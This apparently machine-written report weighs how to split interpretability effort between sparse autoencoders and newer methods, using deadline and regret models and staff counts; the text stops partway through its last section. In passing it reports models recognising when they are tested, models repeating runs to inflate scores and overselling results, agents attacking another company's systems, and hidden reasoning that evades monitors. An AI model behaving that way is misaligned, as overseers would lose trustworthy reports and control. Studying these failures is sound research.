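# How to split interpretability research between the dominant method and new approaches when time is short

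## The decision and the field it concerns

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations. Training sets the numbers in that chain rather than a programmer, so the people who build a model can run and test it without knowing why it gives a particular answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant, in that the developer chooses the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its interpretability team has produced much of the field's best-known work.

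Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a neural network's inner workings they need to understand. Those who pursue what they call "ambitious" interpretability want to reverse-engineer the network's mechanisms completely. Those who prefer what they call "pragmatic" interpretability start from a concrete safety problem and judge their work by whether it helps solve it. Both camps are short of people, and many in both believe they are in what Amodei calls a race with the growing power of AI models.

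Somebody has to decide where the next researcher or grant should go. In this report, an approach is a line of research with its own method and assumptions. The dominant method is the approach that takes the largest share of the field's effort at a given time, whether or not it is right. Exploitation is effort to get more out of the approach that looks best now, and exploration is effort to find out how good an untried or little-tried approach is.

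### What researchers look at

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, whose numbers are called activations. A neuron is one position in the new list, so a layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each word or word fragment in the input.

Researchers can work out what some neurons detect. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Among other checks, they rotated a picture and saw one neuron's response weaken as the response of the neuron for the next angle strengthened. They also set the connections by hand to match their explanation, which largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour.

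A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case. The standard example comes from the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) recount in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", gives the list for "queen". In this example, gender behaves like a direction that one can add or subtract.

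Features in a network connect to form circuits, each of which carries out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by combining window detectors in the upper part of its field of view with wheel detectors in the lower part. Claims like this are falsifiable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its connections.

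Two simpler tools don't require researchers to identify circuits. One is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. To test whether a model represents a message as fraudulent, a researcher could record one layer's activations on a thousand messages that people have already labeled, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present in that layer, but not whether the model uses it.

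Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. The best-known demonstration is *Golden Gate Claude*, a model in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei reports that the model's answers then focused on the bridge, even in unrelated conversations.

A probe can detect only the features that a researcher chose to look for. For much of the field's history, researchers have searched for a method that would list a network's features without anyone naming them first.

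### From single neurons to safety tasks

Interpretability research concentrated on vision models in its early era, which Amodei places between 2014 and 2020. *Curve Detectors*, a companion to *Zoom In*, dates the first hints of curve-detecting neurons to 2013. Researchers hoped that if every neuron had a meaning, and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, they could reverse-engineer a whole network piece by piece.

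Many neurons respond to more than one thing. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a researcher faces 25 possible connections and cannot consider any of them separately. They also found that in the layer after the car detector, the network had spread its car feature across several neurons that mostly detected dogs.

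Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can happen, using networks small enough to inspect completely. In the simplest case, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, which caused only a little interference because the features were seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far this carried over to real networks. But the problem was already pressing in language models because, in Amodei's account, most of their neurons were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

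The response came in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a one-layer language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They separated such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned list. For a list of activations x, the rewriting is

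x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

where b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the input in question. Training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty does the important work. Without it, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the autoencoder could simply memorise the activations and disentangle nothing, while too heavy a penalty throws information away. From a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, after training on 8 billion samples of activations.

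The method then grew quickly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with lists of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one word or fragment. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this work. Other results were less encouraging. In the largest run, about 65% of the features never fired across a sample of ten million words and fragments, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, with no higher figure guaranteed. OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind trained them on its openly available Gemma 2. Because three leading laboratories worked on it, the sparse autoencoder has a stronger claim than any other technique to be the dominant method of those years.

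Researchers next tried to connect the features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a partial stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features and used it to trace which features drove which others on a given prompt. This is called circuit tracing. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The trace suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas as an intermediate step. To test this, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They judged that the technique gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even on those it captured a small part of what the model was doing.

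By this time the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, according to Wiblin, and some of its leaders were changing direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, had given up on complete reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. Their leading example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used plain steering to subtract the direction associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

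Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team historically aimed mainly to understand networks fully but now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, were still extending sparse autoencoders, an older method, in June 2026. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, were refining a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

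### What exploring costs

The sparse autoencoder came out of exploration. After the 2022 work, Bricken and colleagues tried three strategies: building models without superposition, extracting the features from ordinary models after training, and combining the two. The first seemed the cleanest, and they spent significant time on it before concluding that it could not work.

Removing superposition does not produce readable neurons, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, each with a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss is about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so the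 neuron ends up with two meanings even though nothing in the network overlaps.

That was useful to learn, but the weeks spent on models without superposition could not be spent on improving sparse autoencoders. After October 2023, scaling up sparse autoencoders became "a major priority" of the team, as Templeton and colleagues put it, and the people working on it had less time to look for a replacement. The trade-off exists because researchers and computing time are limited, and because it is hard to judge how useful an untried approach is until someone has worked on it.

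The line between exploration and exploitation also moves. Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model was exploration in early 2023 and exploitation by mid-2024. Circuit tracing was a mix of the two, because researchers used it to ask a new question about a kind of feature they already knew how to extract.

### Who decides

The head of a laboratory's interpretability team has the most direct control. They assign staff and computing time and can change both within weeks. They also have access to the internals of commercial models, which outsiders lack; Templeton and colleagues did not disclose even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. A company's leadership can also buy an existing approach. OpenAI held talks with the interpretability start-up Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s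 Eye*.

A funder, whether a foundation or a government programme, chooses which teams to support, for how long and on what conditions, and then depends on their reports. But it can look across institutions as no single laboratory does. The potential recipients work in several kinds of institution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, research organisations such as Apollo Research, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

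Individual researchers control little besides their own time, but that is enough to try an unfashionable approach. Amodei notes that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computing resources. Nanda and colleagues advise individual researchers to set a time limit on open-ended exploration and to try the simplest methods before designing new ones.

The funder's case is the easiest to put into numbers. A funder with eight research teams and two years before the results must be ready has 16 team-years to allocate. This example assumes that the teams are equally able and can change approach without delay. Real teams need time to switch because tools and habits built around one method do not transfer at once, so the assumption somewhat understates the time exploration takes.

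Suppose the funder assigns two teams to an untried approach for the first six months while the other six continue with the dominant method. The trial takes one team-year away from the dominant method. Suppose also that it shows clearly whether the new approach is more productive, but produces nothing else of value. If the new approach proves 50% more productive than the dominant method, all eight teams can switch to it for the remaining 18 months. Their 12 team-years of work would then produce as much as 18 team-years on the dominant method, a gain of six. The trial is worth running if the chance of such a success is better than one in six.

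If the same trial starts at the end of the first year, only four team-years remain when it ends. The gain from a success falls to two team-years, so the funder needs better than even odds of success. A trial run in the last six months still uses a team-year but leaves no time to use the result.

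## Fixing the deadline and the measure of success

The value of the funder's trial depended on how much time was left to use its result. So before dividing effort, a planner has to set the date by which results are needed and decide what will count as a result.

### Amodei's timetable

Amodei's April 2025 essay gives the best-known timetable for interpretability. He bet strongly that, on its current trajectory, the field would produce a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). This scan would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the scan is ready in 2030 and those systems arrive in 2027, the scan will come three years after them.

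Anthropic set itself a nearer goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That year is now weeks away, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it met the goal or gave it up. The May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap does not include the goal among its dated targets. Narrower targets seem to have replaced it. The closest was that, by October 1, 2026, Anthropic would incorporate interpretability findings into its assessments of Claude's behaviour and test its assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models.

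The 2027 goal was also hard to check. "Reliably" and "most" have no numbers attached, and nobody can list all of a model's problems to say what most of them would be. Amodei's essay describes an exercise that could become a test. One team deliberately planted a flaw in a model, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A planner could turn this into a target: by the end of 2027, a team that has never seen the model finds at least eight of ten planted flaws, raises no more than one false alarm, and does better with interpretability tools than without them. Failing would be strong evidence that the scan doesn't work, but passing wouldn't prove that it does, because planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training.

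### Short and long forecasts

Amodei's expectations have barely moved. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might be only one to two years away (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, 2026). In its roadmap, Anthropic similarly considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

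The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used to expect slower progress, predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but he also gave about a 20% chance that a runaway acceleration would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

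Some of the evidence for the short forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI plausibly comes close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.

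Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Todd's extrapolation also assumes that the last parts of a researcher's job will be as easy to automate as the first.

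These forecasts concern different events, so a planner has to choose one as the deadline. For interpretability, the full automation of AI research is a reasonable choice. After that, new models might appear faster than human researchers could examine them, and a method still in development might come too late to influence how anyone builds them. Such a method might still help, so treating the date as a hard cut-off somewhat understates the value of slow projects.

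### Planning over a spread of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks nobody should be sure of a date, because there isn't enough evidence to establish one. His *Broad Timelines* argues that this uncertainty matters most for how people act together, and so for the whole portfolio of work. A planner with many teams can prepare for several dates at once, which a single researcher can hardly do.

Suppose the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year, provided it has not already arrived. A project that takes n years then finishes in time with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.8 for a one-year project and 0.33 for a five-year project. If the two cost the same and are worth nothing when late, the five-year project needs a payoff about 2.4 times as large to match the one-year project's expected value.

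A 20% yearly chance implies a median wait of about three years. The answer changes a great deal with other rates:

| Chance of the deadline each year | Median wait | One-year project finishes in time | Five-year project finishes in time | Payoff the five-year project needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 0.50 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.2 times |

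The top row is close to Amodei's forecast and the bottom row to Erdil's median. Projects of different lengths seldom require the same resources, though. A team that takes on a five-year project could instead run five one-year projects in succession. If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the team would finish 2.7 of those on average before it arrives. To be the better choice, the long project must then be worth about eight times as much as a single short one, compared with five times if there were no deadline.

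A planner who gives equal weight to the top and bottom rows should average the probabilities of finishing, which gives 0.73 for the one-year project and 0.40 for the five-year one. The long project then needs only 1.8 times the payoff of the short one. Averaging the yearly chances instead gives a rate of 27.5%, at which the five-year project finishes in time with probability 0.20, half the correct figure. Nearly all of the long project's chance of finishing comes from the case where the deadline is far off, which an average rate leaves out.

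The weights should also change as time passes. If the first year passes and the deadline hasn't arrived, the even split shifts to about two to one in favour of the long forecast. A plan that rightly favoured short projects in 2026 could be wrong by 2028, even if nobody has learned anything new about interpretability.

### The best method at the end, or benefit along the way

Suppose a company's models misbehave 100 times a month, and its safety team has nine months and three methods of detecting these incidents. The methods catch 60%, 50% and 20% of incidents, but the team doesn't know this in advance. If it uses each method for three months, it misses 150 incidents that the best method would have caught, but it learns which method is best. If it happens to start with the middle method and stays with it, it misses only 90 such incidents, but it ends the nine months with an inferior method.

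Which plan is better depends on what the team is trying to achieve. This is a small bandit problem, which means choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards one can learn only by trying them. Cumulative regret is the total reward lost over the whole period by not using the best option throughout. Staying put is better by that measure, with a regret of 90 against 150 for testing all three. Simple regret measures only how far the option finally chosen falls short of the best one. Testing all three is better by that measure, because it has no shortfall, while staying put falls short by ten incidents a month.

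Cumulative regret fits work whose benefits people need now, such as monitoring deployed models and assessing each new model before release. Every month a team spends on a method that fails leaves people without those benefits. The need for such work is growing. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps ones based on interpretability, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain*. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more.

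Simple regret fits a foundation that cares only about having the best possible scan when AI can automate its own development. It can accept several failed trials and a year without useful output, but a product safety team cannot. Many organisations have both responsibilities and would do better to budget for each separately, since otherwise the monthly demand for working tools will tend to take up the time meant for the search.

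Minimizing simple regret doesn't justify searching until the last day. In the textbook problem, each option has a fixed quality and the chooser can adopt the winner instantly, but an interpretability approach improves as people work on it. A promising idea identified a week before the deadline may be less useful than a mediocre method that people have developed for three years.

### Policies that move the deadline

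Amodei's essay proposes using export controls on chips to gain time for interpretability. If the controls gave the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without such a lead, he expects both sides to reach powerful AI at the same time, and thinks competition would then make any slowdown essentially impossible. The controls alone would not delay the leading companies, which would have to choose to wait. Even a two-year delay would not close the gap of three or more years between his dates for powerful AI and for the scan, unless powerful AI arrives later than he feared or the scan arrives sooner.

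A policy that delays AI by permanently lowering the yearly chance of the deadline arriving favours long projects much more than a single short pause does. Suppose a pause rules out the deadline for exactly one year, after which the 20% yearly chance resumes. The one-year project is now certain to finish in time, and the five-year project's chance rises from 0.33 to 0.41. Both chances have risen by a quarter, so the five-year project still needs 2.4 times the payoff of the one-year project to be equally worthwhile. If a policy instead cuts the yearly chance to 10% for good, the five-year project's chance rises to 0.59, and it needs only 1.5 times the payoff.

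Voluntary slowdowns have so far been a weak basis for planning. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen, but it released a new flagship model in early September. A planner can account for the chance of a lasting slowdown when weighting different forecasts, and raise that estimate when a government adopts a binding rule.

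### The argument for waiting

AI may also change how much a research budget can buy. If AI systems will soon do interpretability research quickly and cheaply, a funder might postpone exploration and leave it to them. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) makes an older version of this argument about threats to humanity's survival in general. It argues that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. Early work may address the wrong problem, or one that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

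Ord gave several considerations that weigh against this. Changing course, improving one's abilities and recruiting people who will recruit others are all worth more the earlier they happen. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin. Exploration is mainly a way of finding out whether to change course, so Ord's framework favours doing it early. He also allows for early specialist research, because it can show which parts of a problem to focus on.

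The case for delay has also weakened since 2014. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. On the short forecasts of 2026, only a year or two remains, so serial depth matters more. Interpretability researchers took from 2022 to 2025 to go from demonstrating superposition in tiny networks to tracing circuits in a commercial model, and each step relied on the one before.

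AI may still shorten the steps, and on well-measured problems it already does. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a way of retraining a model to reduce one fault, such as deception, and tried to improve the model's scores on public tests of that fault. Across ten faults, the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. But eight hours is little time for a person to develop a training method, and every fault came with a test that could score attempts automatically.

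AI systems have done much worse when they had to find a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would raise their scores, and they oversold the results in their write-ups, so people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique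 in their training data still failed to match it.

This was one task, and the models are improving quickly. But other evidence from 2026 is similar. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the same contrast between easily checked tasks and open-ended research from two case studies. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

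Some interpretability work is much easier to score than the rest. AI systems already write descriptions of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes an agent that would go further by locating the source of a model's error, comparing several ways to correct it and verifying the result. This is a research agenda, not a working system. It is much harder to score whether an explanation of a mechanism is correct or whether a new approach is worth pursuing.

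The funder's example shows why this matters. Take the same eight teams, two years and six-month trial, but suppose that in the second year AI makes the teams four times as fast. The table gives the chance of success above which a trial is worth running:

| What AI speeds up in the second year | Trial starts now | Trial starts after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| Trials and development alike | 1 in 18 | 1 in 14 |
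| Development of known approaches only | 1 in 18 | 1 in 2 |

If AI speeds up everything, a late trial can be justified, but an early one is still better because it uses teams' time when they are not yet very productive and gives an answer before the productive year begins. If AI speeds up only development, which fits the evidence so far better, a late trial is as hard to justify as it was without AI. The funder should wait in a narrower case, where AI could run the trial instantly and at no cost after a year and the chance of success is below one in two.

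Faster AI research also brings the deadline closer, so the funder should not assume that it gives interpretability more time. If everything doubles in speed, a five-year project takes two and a half years, but a deadline five years away also arrives in two and a half. Interpretability gets further before the deadline only if AI speeds it up more than the rest of the field, but companies can measure a model's capability more easily than the correctness of an explanation. A funder who expects AI to automate research soon has reason to postpone the trials that a benchmark can score and start now on those that depend on a researcher's judgement.

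## Counting where interpretability effort goes now

The funder in the earlier example kept six of its eight teams on the dominant method and moved the other two to an untried approach. Before doing the same, a real funder would want to know which method is dominant and how many people elsewhere already work on the alternatives.

The most detailed public count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It divides the field into about 70 research agendas, each a group of papers and teams with similar methods or aims, and estimates the full-time staff of most of them. It covers the year to 30 November 2025, so its figures are a year old. Arb estimated that the whole safety field was growing by around 20% a year. It has considered replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one.

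### Fourteen agendas

Arb files 14 agendas under interpretability. The shares below use the midpoint of each staff range, and the last column gives the number of papers and posts Arb lists for the year.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Staff | Share | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out a network's circuits and what they compute | 100–200 | 23% | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into features, mainly with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 11% | 44 |
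| Monitoring concepts | Find and watch directions for concepts such as deception | 50–100 | 11% | 11 |
| Activation engineering | Steer models by editing activations | 20–100 | 9% | 15 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 | 7% | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to concrete safety problems | 30–60 | 7% | 3 |
| Other interpretability | Try ideas from physics, philosophy and elsewhere | 30–60 | 7% | 19 |
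| Extracting latent knowledge | Recover what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 5% | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Build classifiers that flag dishonest answers | 10–50 | 5% | 11 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 | 5% | 14 |
| Representation geometry | Study the shapes that a model's representations form | 10–50 | 5% | 13 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 3% | 9 |
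| Causal abstractions | Test whether a network carries out a given algorithm | 10–30 | 3% | 3 |
| Human inductive biases | Compare how networks and people learn | 4 | 1% | 6 |

The midpoints add up to 659 people, the low ends to 384 and the high ends to 934. These are rough guesses. Arb's team spent about two hours on each entry and says it specializes in almost none of the subjects, although it asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best.

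Which approach is largest depends on whether we count staff or papers. Reverse engineering has twice the staff of sparse coding, but sparse coding has a third more papers, possibly because it is easy to make small changes to sparse autoencoders. Arb's list includes BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Binary versions. The boundary between the two approaches is also unclear, since Arb lists the main paper on circuit tracing under sparse coding but defines reverse engineering as finding circuits. A planner can therefore use the 2025 paper count to justify calling sparse autoencoders the dominant method, but not the staff estimates alone.

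The paper counts also have problems. Arb used language models to help collect and sort links, and a reader found that another part of the review listed three papers by the company AE Studio under made-up titles, though the links were real. Arb has since corrected the titles.

### How concentrated the field is

A list of 14 agendas makes the field look more evenly spread than it is, because one of them has 150 people and another has four. The usual correction is to square each agenda's share of the staff and add up the squares:

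C = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₄²

C is the chance that two people picked at random (with replacement) work on the same agenda. Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of approaches, which would be 14 if the staff were split equally among 14 agendas and 1 if everyone worked on the same one.

With the midpoints above, C is 0.11 and the effective number is 9.1, so the field is about as spread out as one with nine agendas of equal size. Within Arb's ranges, the effective number falls to 4.8 if reverse engineering has 200 people and every other agenda is at the bottom of its range, and rises to 12 if the split is as even as the ranges allow.

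Arb may also have counted some people twice. Its entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability list the same ten people and the same range of 30 to 60 staff. Counting that group once lowers the effective number to 8.2.

Including more agendas has the opposite effect. Arb lists three related ones elsewhere in its review: using AI systems to explain other AI systems (15 to 30 staff), training models to describe their own internal states (2 to 20), and a mathematical programme on "heuristic explanations" of networks (1 to 10). Adding these to the original 14 raises the effective number to 10. None of these adjustments matters as much as whether the agendas are really independent of each other.

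### Agendas that depend on the same assumption

Spreading effort across approaches protects a field only if one can fail without the others failing too. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering all normally assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, so they are less separate than they look. If the concepts that matter for safety are represented some other way, all three will miss them.

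Seven of Arb's agendas depend heavily on this assumption: sparse coding, monitoring concepts, activation engineering, lie detectors, latent knowledge, model diffing and pragmatic interpretability. Together they have 335 people at the midpoints, or 51% of the total. Reverse engineering and causal abstractions depend on a different assumption, that a network carries out algorithms people can recover and state. Data attribution and learning dynamics are both attempts to explain a model through its training. If the other three agendas each stay separate, the 14 form six groups.

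One could go further. Much reverse engineering describes circuits as connections between features, and those features are usually directions too. Putting the two largest groups together gives the last row of this table:

| How the agendas are grouped | Share of the largest group | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 separate | 23% | 9.1 |
| Six groups with a shared assumption | 51% | 2.9 |
| The two largest groups merged as well | 77% | 1.6 |

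The last row is probably too broad, since some reverse engineering works on a network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and doesn't rely on directions in the activations. The middle row is also a judgement, because a lie detector could still work if sparse autoencoders failed, provided that honesty is a direction and most other concepts are not.

Merging treats two approaches as either identical or unrelated, but a planner can also treat them as partly alike. For each pair of agendas in the same group, the planner adds to C twice the product of their shares, multiplied by how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective number is 9.1 again if the likeness is 0, 4.4 if it is one half, and 2.9 if it is 1. The decimal places mean little because the staff ranges are so uncertain that the seven agendas that rely on directions could have anywhere from 30% to 71% of the staff. Still,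 it is hard to find a reasonable grouping in which interpretability has nine independent chances of success.

Researchers in the field know that the assumption is contested. Arb's list of critiques of reverse engineering includes one called *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*.

### Natural language autoencoders

Two of the most prominent methods of late 2026 did not exist in published form when Arb did its count. Anthropic introduced both.

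The first is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives the activations from one point in the model's computation and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second copy sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training minimises the average of

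‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. The score that the researchers report is one minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, which already gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The first copy then writes several descriptions of the same activations. The researchers reinforce the ones that allow a better reconstruction and penalize the copy if its writing drifts too far from where it started. The finished versions score between 0.6 and 0.8.

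A sparse autoencoder is limited to its list of features, and someone has to work out what each one means. A natural language autoencoder can describe anything that can be put into words, and people can read the result directly. For example, during training, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

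The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model by the difference. The model wrote about a mouse or a house instead, but only in about half of the attempts.

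The main weakness is that the descriptions contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers focus on these. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents without it.

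A researcher named Chalnev independently arrived at a design closely related to Anthropic's, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for popular open models. Four of the Anthropic researchers had also worked on "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Arb listed that project under training models to describe their own internal states, the agenda with 2 to 20 staff that it did not file under interpretability. A planner who looked only at the 14 agendas in the table would therefore have missed the closest forerunner of the new method.

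### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the second new method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. The paper argues that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are a layer's activations, and the outputs are what the model computes later. The table depends on the text the model is processing, so the researchers average it over many positions in many texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by the averaged table gives the words that those activations tend to push the model towards.

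Some positions give very noisy tables, which spoil the plain average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey set out to correct this in October. They sorted the activations into clusters, computed a Jacobian for each cluster and learned how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly meant throwing out the bad clusters. Their version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is still a single table for each layer, so other researchers can replace the original with it without changing anything else.

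This means the lens takes much less compute to use than two copies of a language model. Its output is also more limited, because it ranks single words or word fragments, while an autoencoder can write a sentence.

The lens and natural language autoencoders both still analyze activations, so they diversify the field less than their novelty suggests. The lens is a direction-based approach, since it applies the same linear calculation to every input. Natural language autoencoders are harder to classify because they don't require each concept to have its own direction, but they can only describe what is present in one layer's activations at one position.

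### Approaches that start from the weights or from training

Parameter decomposition avoids the activations and takes apart the weights. If W stands for all of a network's weights, the aim is to write

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

so that the network needs only a few of the parts for any one input. Researchers can test a proposed split by removing the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need and checking that the output stays nearly the same. Each part would then be a piece of the network's machinery, whereas a feature from a sparse autoencoder describes what the machinery is working on.

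Very few people seem to be working on parameter decomposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, is one of three papers on the subject among the 33 that Arb lists for reverse engineering. If staff were split in the same proportions as papers, about 14 people would be working on it, or 2% of the field.

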